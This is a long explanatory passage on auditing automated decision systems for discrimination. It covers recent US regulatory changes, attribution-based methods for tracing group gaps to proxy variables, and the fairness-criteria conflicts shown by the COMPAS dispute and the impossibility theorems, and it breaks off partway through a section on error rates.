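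The Justice Department has since called the federal government's own guidelines unconstitutional, in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid such results. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which White firefighters had done better, because it faced a lawsuit if it used them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing out the results was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the exam.

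Defenders of the guidelines can answer that an employer may keep a test with unequal results if it can show the test is valid. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers the proof too burdensome, with 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation depending on the type of study. The Office would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related, and impose liability only where the evidence suggests intentional discrimination. Statistics on group differences could still be part of that evidence.

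The opinion acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind them through a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and separately to end the requirement to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact cases under it, and courts might still find the guidelines' methods persuasive.

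New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor computes impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that produce a score, the ratios compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require a significance test, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help someone sue under another law. The audit also doesn't show whether the tool overlooks good candidates from one group more often than from another, because it uses no data on job performance.

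Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further but never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters, and to carry out yearly impact assessments. The company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, which Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* describes as focused on transparency. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change, lists the duty of care and the impact assessments among the provisions removed in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

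From January 2027, companies in Colorado will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences such a decision. Someone who gets an unfavourable result can have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider. The company must also describe the system's role in the decision within 30 days. But knowing why the system scored them low doesn't show a rejected applicant how often it rejects people like them, and the new law doesn't require anyone to measure that rate.

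## Tracing a difference between groups to proxy variables

A gap in selection rates or average scores doesn't show which inputs produce it. Feature attribution can help, because an auditor can average individual people's attribution scores over a whole group. Developers often delete race or sex from a model's inputs to prevent unequal treatment, so the auditor usually has to look for proxies among the remaining inputs.

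### Why a deleted attribute scores zero

Suppose lenders used to approve 70 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group and 40 per cent from another group of the same size, based only on ethnicity. Nine tenths of the first group live in the north of the city, and nine tenths of the second in the south. A developer trains a model on these decisions with postcode as an input but not ethnicity. The model's best prediction is the approval rate in each area, which is 67 per cent in the north and 43 per cent in the south. The average prediction is 64.6 per cent for the first group and 45.4 per cent for the second, so about 19 of the original 30 percentage points remain.

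If the auditor adds ethnicity back to the records as an extra column and computes Shapley values by filling in missing inputs independently of the known ones, ethnicity gets exactly zero because the model ignores it. The zero is correct but gives no information about the gap between groups. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) nevertheless proposes to test for demographic parity by checking whether the protected attribute's SHAP values are negligible.

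*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this check fails even with conditional filling-in. A model's output equals its only relevant input, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The protected attribute is the square of that input, so one group has the values −2 and 2 and the other has −1 and 1. Conditional filling-in also gives the attribute zero, because the average output is 0 in both groups. But a lender who approves everyone with an output above 1.5 approves half of the first group and nobody from the second.

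A protected attribute can also have an importance score close to zero even when the model has access to it. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a network on American census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars. Race had an average importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for years of education, but the impact ratio by race was 0.564. They interpret this as proxy discrimination. The scores suggest that other inputs account for most of the gap, but they don't show whether those inputs are proxies for race or legitimate predictors of income.

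### Splitting the gap between features

Consider a score that is half postcode plus half income, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the two groups' average scores divides as follows:

| | Group A average | Group B average | Difference | Share of the gap (half the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Score | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

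Postcode accounts for four fifths of the gap, although both inputs have the same weight, because the groups differ much more in postcode.

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* describes the general version. Each person's Shapley values add up to their output minus the average output, which cancels when the auditor averages the values within each group and subtracts. This leaves

mean_A(*f*) − mean_B(*f*) = Σᵢ [mean_A(φᵢ) − mean_B(φᵢ)]

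Both groups need the same baseline. If the auditor compared each person with the average of their own group, the differences would average zero in both groups and the explanation would show no gap. The auditor can also apply the same calculation to part of the population. With a fraud model, for example, the auditor could include only honest people and find which inputs raise one group's scores above the other's.

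Shares can also be negative. If postcode adds 0.20 to the gap and another input subtracts 0.20, the groups have equal average scores, and only the breakdown shows that each input affects the groups differently.

Postcode's share of the gap is 0.20, but deleting postcode might not shrink the gap by that much, because a retrained model might put more weight on income or on another input that predicts where people live.

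Computing the shares requires querying the model. For cases where an auditor has only records, or where a person makes the final decision, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes estimating each feature's "potential" contribution from statistical dependence in the data. This estimate can't distinguish an input that affects the decisions from one that is only associated with them.

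### Non-linear models and cut-offs

In a non-linear model, the shares still add up to the gap, but a feature can have a large share even if its average is the same in both groups. Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants who have both a permanent job and savings and 0 for everyone else. In group A, half the applicants have both and half have neither. In group B, half have only the job and half have only the savings. Jobs and savings are equally common in the two groups, but the average output is 0.5 in group A and 0 in group B. If the groups are the same size and left-out features are filled in independently, each feature's share is 0.25, half the gap. The whole difference comes from how the features combine, which the two shares don't show.

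Applying a cut-off to a linear score makes the decision non-linear, because the outcome can only be yes or no. In the earlier example of a score made of postcode and income, suppose everyone has exactly their group's average values. With a cut-off of 0.60, the lender approves everyone in group A, who score 0.70, and nobody in group B, who score 0.45. Someone with group A's postcode value and group B's income would score 0.65 and pass, while someone with the opposite combination would score 0.50 and fail. Postcode alone therefore decides the outcome and accounts for 100 per cent of the gap in approvals.

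If the lender lowers the cut-off to 0.48, either group A's postcode or its income is enough to pass, so each input accounts for half of the gap in approvals. Income accounts for a fifth of the gap in scores at either cut-off, but for none of the gap in approvals at the higher cut-off and half at the lower one. An auditor who wants to explain unequal selection rates should therefore compute the attributions for the decision itself, at the cut-off the organisation uses.

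### Predicting group membership

An auditor can also train a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's inputs. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the inputs contain little information about the group that the second model can detect. A high AUC shows that the inputs could serve as proxies, but the first model may not use them that way. With enough inputs, almost any protected attribute becomes predictable, so this test would flag most models.

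Mougan and colleagues instead predict the group from the attributions, in what they call an equal treatment test:

1. Divide the data into three parts and train the model on one of them. An auditor with a finished model can skip this step.
2. Compute the Shapley values of everyone in the second part, leaving out the protected attribute itself.
3. Train a classifier, the "inspector", to predict the group from these values.
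4. Measure the inspector's AUC on the third part. A value of 0.5 means that it detected no difference.

In a simulation with 10,000 cases, one input was correlated with the protected attribute but irrelevant to the outcome, and the model had learned not to use it. The test based on inputs still raised a false alarm, which became stronger as the correlation increased. The score of the test based on attributions stayed near 0.5.

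The researchers also ran the test on US census income data, comparing pairs of racial groups. The inspector usually distinguished the groups better from the attributions than from the model's outputs alone. Its weights indicated that education was a strong proxy for race, while weekly working hours mattered less.

The equal treatment test requires each person's group but not their actual outcome. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, therefore recommends it for newly deployed models, whose predictions nobody can check yet. A related test compares attributions on the training data with those on new data to detect changes in the model's behavior.

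A value of 0.5 may also mean that the inspector is too weak to detect a difference between the groups. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression, which would fail to detect the difference in their own example with the squares because the attributions are symmetric around zero in both groups.

The name "equal treatment" is also somewhat misleading. A model that applies the same formula to everyone fails the test whenever the groups differ in an input it uses, however relevant that input is. Mougan and colleagues criticise demographic parity because it may require a model to favour one group's members over better-qualified people. But they prove that any model passing their test satisfies demographic parity, since the output is the sum of the attributions. Their criterion is therefore stricter and open to the same criticism.

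Popoola and Sheppard propose a condition that avoids this problem by comparing explanations only between people with the same values on all task-relevant inputs. Applying the condition requires deciding which inputs are relevant.

### Measuring the influence of a proxy inside the model

With access to the model's internals, an auditor can look for a proxy among its intermediate calculations. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, say that a model uses a proxy if one of its components is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the decision. They measure the two properties separately. For a component *C* and a protected attribute *Z*,

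association = 1 − [H(*C*|*Z*) + H(*Z*|*C*)] / H(*C*, *Z*)

where H(*C*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *C* that remains once *Z* is known, and H(*C*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when a random person's value of *C* is replaced with another random person's value:

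influence = P[*g*(*x*, *C*(*x*)) ≠ *g*(*x*, *C*(*x*′))]

where *x* and *x*′ are the two people and *g* is the rest of the model.

The main example from Datta and colleagues is a bank in a city with four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the two white areas, the component "lives in a white area" is a proxy for race. If it lends in one white and one Black area, perhaps because both are suburbs, the component "lives in a suburb" has no association with race. The full postcode still predicts race, but race doesn't predict the full postcode. Datta and colleagues require association in both directions to avoid flagging such harmless uses.

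A bank could also hide its use of race. Suppose half the people in each area want a loan, and the bank makes offers to those who want one in white areas and to those who don't in Black areas. Both groups get offers at the same rate, so a comparison of selection rates finds no difference. The equal treatment test can miss this too. If the groups are the same size, postcode and interest each get an attribution of +0.25 for everyone with an offer and −0.25 for everyone without one, whatever their race. But if areas match race perfectly, the component "lives in a white area" has an association of 1 with race, and it has an influence of 0.5 on the offers.

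Datta and colleagues also removed gender from the 1994 census records and trained a decision tree to predict income, as a bank might when deciding on loans. The tree's first split used relationship status, which largely reveals gender because its values include "husband" and "wife". Their repair method weakened the proxy by replacing part of the tree with a constant, though they note that removing the gender information from the relationship field would be better.

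The method works on linear models, decision trees and rule lists, but not on deep networks, and it can miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination. Its results also depend on how a developer wrote the program, because it examines the steps of the calculation. Datta and colleagues chose this approach because they proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties they consider natural.

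### Reasons that apply to only one group

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) use logic instead of attribution scores. They define an explanation as a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. They add background knowledge, meaning constraints that all real people satisfy. An explanation involves proxy discrimination if it doesn't mention the protected attribute but all the real people it applies to have the same value of that attribute.

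In a set of German credit records, no woman who was single had borrowed money for a car. Sonna and Grastien treat this as background knowledge, so "single" and "car" together imply "male". A fictional applicant called Yahya is told that he is a good credit risk because of his age, his savings, the loan's duration, and the fact that he is single and wants to buy a car. Although this explanation doesn't mention gender, no woman in the data could have received it.

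Wherever a proxy exists, one can provably build two models that make the same decisions for every real person, even though only one of them uses the protected attribute. If that attribute is gender, a paired test that changes only gender would find bias only in the model that uses it. The two models' decisions differ only for combinations of attributes that don't occur in the data, such as a single woman buying a car.

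This definition is strict. A postcode where 95 per cent of residents belong to one ethnic group doesn't count as a proxy, because it doesn't imply ethnicity with certainty. The background knowledge can also be wrong, since the next applicant may be a single woman who wants a car.

### When retraining changes the answer

The main weakness of tracing a gap with attributions is that the split between two nearly interchangeable inputs can change from one training run to the next. Suppose postcode and income are highly correlated and each differs by 0.5 between the groups. One run might give postcode a weight of 0.4 and income a weight of 0.1, and another might do the reverse. The gap is 0.25 either way, but postcode contributes 0.20 in the first model and 0.05 in the second.

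Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of such features can't have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it matches the order of the attributions in each model.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

The proof assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, such as postcode and income, some models rely more on one and some more on the other. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say postcode above income. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every model, so it isn't faithful to the models that rely more on income.

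Caraker and colleagues argue that such opposed models must exist if swapping the two features leaves the data statistically unchanged, the type of model allows the swap, and training is partly random but has no built-in preference for either feature. Under these conditions, the two orders are equally likely.

Real features are rarely so symmetrical. The researchers simulated two correlated features with slightly different effects on the outcome and measured how often two retrained models disagreed about their order:

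| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.1 | By 0.2 | By 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 53% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 44% |

A second experiment in the same paper found no disagreement for a correlation of 0.90 and a difference of 0.2, so the exact limits are uncertain. Still, interchangeable features seem to be a common problem, as 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets in a survey had unstable rankings.

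Caraker and colleagues conclude that auditing a single model for proxy discrimination is "a coin flip" when a proxy and an acceptable feature are interchangeable. This overstates the problem for an auditor of a deployed model, because their two audits reach opposite results by examining two different models, which may really rely on different features. Exact Shapley values don't change for one fixed model. The finding still means that an audit result may not hold after the next retraining, and that a developer could retrain until postcode happens to rank low.

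One remedy, called DASH, is to train about 25 models with different random seeds and average the sizes of their SHAP values. Interchangeable features then get roughly equal scores. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced disagreements from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent. Some pairs of features need many more models. With 25 models, the order of two tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset still changed in 29.8 per cent of comparisons, and the accompanying formula suggests using about 120 models.

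The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not what the deployed model does. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest also reporting the single model's values, with a warning. An outside auditor may also be unable to retrain the model. Adding up the shares of interchangeable inputs is an alternative that takes less computation. In the example above, postcode and income together account for 0.25 in both models. This total is stable, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the suspected proxy or on the acceptable input.

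### Proxy or legitimate predictor

Even a reliable breakdown of the gap doesn't determine which inputs are acceptable to use. Mougan and colleagues call education a "highly discriminatory proxy" for race in their income model, but education is also an obvious predictor of income.

One argument for allowing an input that correlates with group membership is that nearly everything useful to a lender or employer differs somewhat between groups, so banning all such inputs would leave almost nothing. Leaving out a relevant input can also hurt members of the disadvantaged group who do well on it. Datta and colleagues found that a credit model trained on Japanese data relied on joblessness, which was weakly associated with gender, and they suggest that business necessity could excuse its use.

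An input that predicts the outcome can still pass on earlier discrimination. Education, for instance, can do this if one group had worse schools, and an employer may also require far more of it than the job needs. In the 1971 Supreme Court case on disparate impact, a company required a high-school diploma for jobs where, according to Datta and colleagues, a diploma had little to do with competence. The same input can therefore be reasonable for predicting income but discriminatory in hiring.

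Checking whether an input still predicts the outcome within each group helps with some of these disputes, though the outcome itself may be a poor measure of what matters. Sometimes developers can keep the relevant part of an input and drop the rest, such as by replacing "husband" and "wife" with "married". For other inputs, someone has to judge whether the use is appropriate. Datta and colleagues include this judgement in their definition, so a model discriminates by proxy only if a person or institution has judged that particular use inappropriate.

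*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found that many ignore this step. It sorted their claims about explanations and fairness into seven types, including claims that explanations help people detect unfairness, reduce it or judge it for themselves. Many claims were vague, lacked an ethical justification or overstated what the methods could do. Some articles treated explanations as necessary for fairness, although auditors can compare error rates without them. Others assumed that explanations were enough to ensure fairness, but a perfectly transparent model can still be unfair.

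Deck and colleagues ask researchers to specify which explanation method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it helps and who benefits. The gap breakdown meets this standard fairly well. It uses Shapley values to show an auditor which inputs account for a difference in average scores, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant who wants to know whether the bank should use postcodes.

The survey also cites an objection by Balkir and colleagues to using explanations to repair models. They suspect that such methods can at best produce a "colourblind" model, which ignores the protected attribute, and that this has much the same problems as deleting the attribute from the data. One reason is that the same fact can mean different things in different groups. For instance, a two-year break in employment may be weaker evidence of unreliability in a group whose members more often take time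 off to raise children.

Sonna and Grastien's account allows for this. They define fairness as giving the same decision to people with the same aptitude, a quality that matters for the task and doesn't depend on group, even if it shows up in different facts for different groups. A fair model might then have to take group membership into account, which anti-discrimination law often restricts. It would also need a rule for translating one group's facts into the other's, and Sonna and Grastien assume that such a rule exists without showing how to find it.

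## Why fairness criteria conflict and which ones matter

A court that uses a risk model probably wants the model's flags to be equally reliable for every group and its mistakes to be equally frequent in every group, but it generally can't have both when base rates differ. This problem became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts in several American states have used such scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

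### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two petty thefts in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with some juvenile misdemeanours, and a friend had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter worth 80 dollars in total. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth 86 dollars. COMPAS scored Borden's risk of reoffending as 8 and Prater's as 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

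Two cases prove little, so the newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County and checked who had a new arrest within two years. It counted every score of 5 or more as a flag. The rates below follow from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest) | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
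| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| True positive rate | 1,369/1,901 = 72% | 505/966 = 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |
| Share of unflagged people with no new arrest | 990/1,522 = 65% | 1,139/1,600 = 71% |

COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants, and it failed to flag 48 per cent of the white defendants who reoffended but only 28 per cent of the Black ones. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people, although the COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race.

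Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), the company argued that the right measure was how often a flag, or the absence of one, turned out to be correct, rather than the false positive and false negative rates. On that measure the groups differ by only 4 to 6 percentage points. ProPublica had published these figures too, so the two sides disagreed mainly about which measures matter.

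ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same criminal history and later record. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Northpointe objected to comparing defendants by what they went on to do. The error rates make that kind of comparison, and so does this analysis, since it holds later arrests fixed.

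### Deriving the conflict

The rates in the table are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The model correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N* of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

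FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. In the earlier example, PPV and TPR were both 60 per cent in groups A and B, and the base rates were 50 and 25 per cent. The formula gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40 per cent for group A and 0.333 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 13.3 per cent for group B, which matches the counts. The only exception is a model whose flags are never wrong, because then PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero.

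The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. Across all defendants, the PPV was 61 per cent and the TPR 63 per cent. With these values for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, mostly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

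Equal error rates would have made flags less reliable for white defendants than for Black defendants. If both groups had had the overall true and false positive rates (63 and 32 per cent), 67 per cent of flags would have been correct for Black defendants but only 56 per cent for white defendants. Northpointe's critics could then have complained that the tool overstated how dangerous white defendants were.

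### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70 per cent have the outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
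- **Balance for the negative class:** people who don't have it also get the same average score in each group.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome, so the group's average score equals its base rate *p*:

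(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

This has to hold for both groups. If their base rates differ, that is possible only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, the averages can't match for both kinds of people. In the calibrated scores given earlier, people with the outcome have an average score of 0.52 in both groups, but people without it average 0.48 in group A and 0.16 in group B.

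If base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three conditions, though such a score is useless for telling people apart. Equal base rates don't guarantee that a particular model meets the conditions. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a judge who estimates risk without software faces the same limits.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is approximately perfect or the base rates are approximately equal. The closer the score comes to meeting the conditions, the closer prediction must be to perfect or the base rates to equal. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and balanced for people who reoffend, with the base rates from Broward County. It would have to give reoffenders an average score of at least 0.88 to keep the gap between the groups' average scores for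 everyone else below 0.05. COMPAS was far from this, since it ranked random pairs of defendants correctly only about two thirds of the time. With base rates of 50 and 48 per cent, even a weak score could keep the gap below 0.05.

*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) extends these results. Camp assumes, roughly, that one group's share of the people at a given risk level grows as risk rises. Under this assumption, groups with different outcome rates must differ on most of the common measures, and Camp gives minimum sizes for some of the gaps.

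Without such an assumption, calibration doesn't rule out equal error rates. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that the two are compatible, which is easy to miss because so many summaries describe the theorems as a conflict between them. In this invented case, the base rates are 50 and 33 per cent:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0.80: 80 people with the outcome, 20 without | 0.67: 80 with, 40 without |
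| Lower score | 0.20: 20 with, 80 without | 0.11: 20 with, 160 without |

The scores are calibrated. If the model flags everyone who scores above 0.5, the true positive rate is 80 per cent and the false positive rate 20 per cent in both groups. The groups differ in the share of flagged people who are true positives (80 and 67 per cent) and in the average scores used in Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions. So Northpointe couldn't have defended the gap in error rates by pointing to calibration alone. Whether a calibrated model has such a gap depends on how risk is distributed within each group.

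### One threshold, different error rates

Suppose a court knows every defendant's true risk and detains everyone whose risk is at least 50 per cent. Each group has 200 defendants:

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| 60% risk (detained) | 100 people | 50 people |
| 20% risk (released) | 100 people | 150 people |
| People who would not reoffend | 40 + 80 = 120 | 20 + 120 = 140 |
| False positive rate | 40/120 = 33% | 20/140 = 14% |

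The court treats people with the same risk identically, whatever their group. Group E's false positive rate is still more than twice as high as group F's, only because more of group E's members have a high risk. To equalise the rates, the court could detain 33 people from group F whose risk is 20 per cent, or release 57 people from group E whose risk is 60 per cent. Either way, it would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

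Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A test of whether a court applies one standard to everyone would compare people at the margin, meaning the least risky people it detains in each group. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin, so they change with the shape of a group's risk distribution. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a gap in error rates reflects these distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

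They tested this on the Broward County data by building their own model of violent reoffending, for which the recorded base rates were 21 per cent for Black defendants and 12 per cent for white defendants. The model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups (AUC 0.76 and 0.75), yet with a single threshold of 25 per cent the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. A lack of information about Black defendants therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap. Discarding information could even close it. When they merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them all the average score, the false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. This degraded model would select Black defendants for detention largely by chance rather than by risk.

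Policing can also change the false positive rate. If officers began arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and courts released them because their risk of violence was low, the rate for Black defendants would fall. It would be odd to call this an improvement in fairness, because just as many people would be wrongly detained. The rate would fall only because that number is divided by a larger number of people who don't reoffend.

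Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. People whom a court wrongly detains can complain that it made an error, but on Long's view the false positive rate doesn't show that their group membership put them at higher risk of that error. In the example, an innocent member of group E with a 60 per cent risk would also have been detained as a member of group F. This argument is convincing if the risk estimates are right, but if they are too high for group E, perhaps because the model learned from unreliable arrest records, the gap in error rates may result from real unfairness.

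### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Corbett-Davies and Goel are no more willing to rely on calibration, because a bank could discriminate on purpose with perfectly calibrated scores. Suppose it lends to anyone with an estimated default risk below 15 per cent, and most Black applicants live in the south of the city:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants | 80 with a 5% risk | 50 with a 5% risk |
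| Risky applicants | 20 with a 30% risk | 50 with a 35% risk |
| Average risk | 10% | 20% |

Suppose also that, within each area, Black and white applicants default equally often. If the bank ignores income and credit history and scores people only by area, everyone in the north gets 0.10 and everyone in the south gets 0.20. These scores are calibrated for both races. The bank then lends to everyone in the north and rejects everyone in the south, including the 50 applicants there who are as safe as its best northern customers. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

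A profit-seeking lender loses money when it turns away good customers, so it has some reason not to do this deliberately. But a developer can unintentionally cause the same result by leaving out an input that would have separated safe applicants from risky ones. So even when a model is well calibrated, an auditor should ask what information it leaves out.

### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that a criterion may not be a requirement of fairness, and he uses a thought experiment to find out which ones aren't. If so, the impossibility theorems don't by themselves prove that every model is unfair in some way, although some people read them as proof of this.

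Everyone gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to room A or room B at random. A model has to predict whose coin will land heads. It reads the label, uses that number as the risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the rooms turn out as follows, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
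| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The argument has three premises:

1. The model is perfectly fair to people in both rooms. It ignores the room, uses the only relevant fact, and no other model could predict better.
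2. It violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected from the literature, including equal error rates and predictive parity, although the base rates are equal.
3. A perfectly fair model can't violate a genuine requirement of fairness.

So none of the ten criteria is a requirement. Only calibration within groups holds, because a coin labelled 0.6 lands heads 60 per cent of the time in either room. Infra-marginality again explains why the others fail, since Room B is full of coins close to 0.5, which are hard to predict.

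The second premise can be checked by arithmetic, and the third is nearly true by definition, so critics have to dispute the first or deny that the conclusion matters for real models. A critic might say that nothing is at stake when a model predicts coin flips. Hedden answers that attaching prizes and penalties to the predictions need not make them unfair to the people in either room.

The differences between rooms and races are a bigger problem. Hedden concedes that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and influences people's circumstances and behaviour. The example also relies on small rooms. If thousands of people went to each room at random, the two mixes of coins would be nearly identical and the gaps would almost disappear. A large gap between real groups of thousands therefore has some systematic cause, which may or may not be unfair. A coin's label also contains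 everything anyone could know about the coin, whereas a real model may predict less accurately for one group because its developer collected worse data on that group.

None of this refutes Hedden's conclusion, which is only that unequal error rates don't by themselves make a model unfair. Hedden accepts that they can be evidence of unfairness, which may matter more to an auditor than the argument does.

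### Objections to calibration

Hedden's positive case for calibration is that the same score should be equally strong evidence whatever a person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a score of 8 is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily is white, 20 years old and female, and she has a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome depends on which group one puts her in:

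| People with a score of 8 who are | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| 20 years old | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White, 20 years old and female | 70% |

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race guarantees that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black man's 8 only if race is the right group for both of them, and nobody has argued that it is. Calibrating for more groups helps only partly, because any imperfect model is miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it gets wrong.

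COMPAS scores were about equally calibrated for Black and white defendants, but not for men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 per cent of the time. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5, so a judge who relied on the score alone would have detained some women while releasing riskier men. To keep its scores accurate, Wisconsin takes a protected attribute into account by using separate tools for men and women.

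Hu's objection undermines a popular justification for calibration, but other justifications may still hold. The objection also applies to other group criteria when people use them to draw conclusions about individuals. An auditor can accept it and still treat miscalibration as a sign that something needs fixing.

Others deny that fairness requires calibration. Hu discusses a counterexample by Benjamin Eva, in which an insurer's scores are miscalibrated against older drivers with good credit and in favour of older drivers with bad credit. The two errors cancel out, so Eva considers the scores fair to older drivers overall. Hu replies that this doesn't help an older driver with good credit, which seems right if fairness is owed to individuals. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we don't think miscalibration is unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that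 it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

### Error rates as a warning sign

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) gives a more modest defense of error-rate comparisons. Hellman argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were measuring different things. Northpointe's measure, whether a score is equally accurate for both groups, matters for what a judge should believe about a defendant. Fairness usually concerns what the judge does, so that measure is poorly suited to assessing it.

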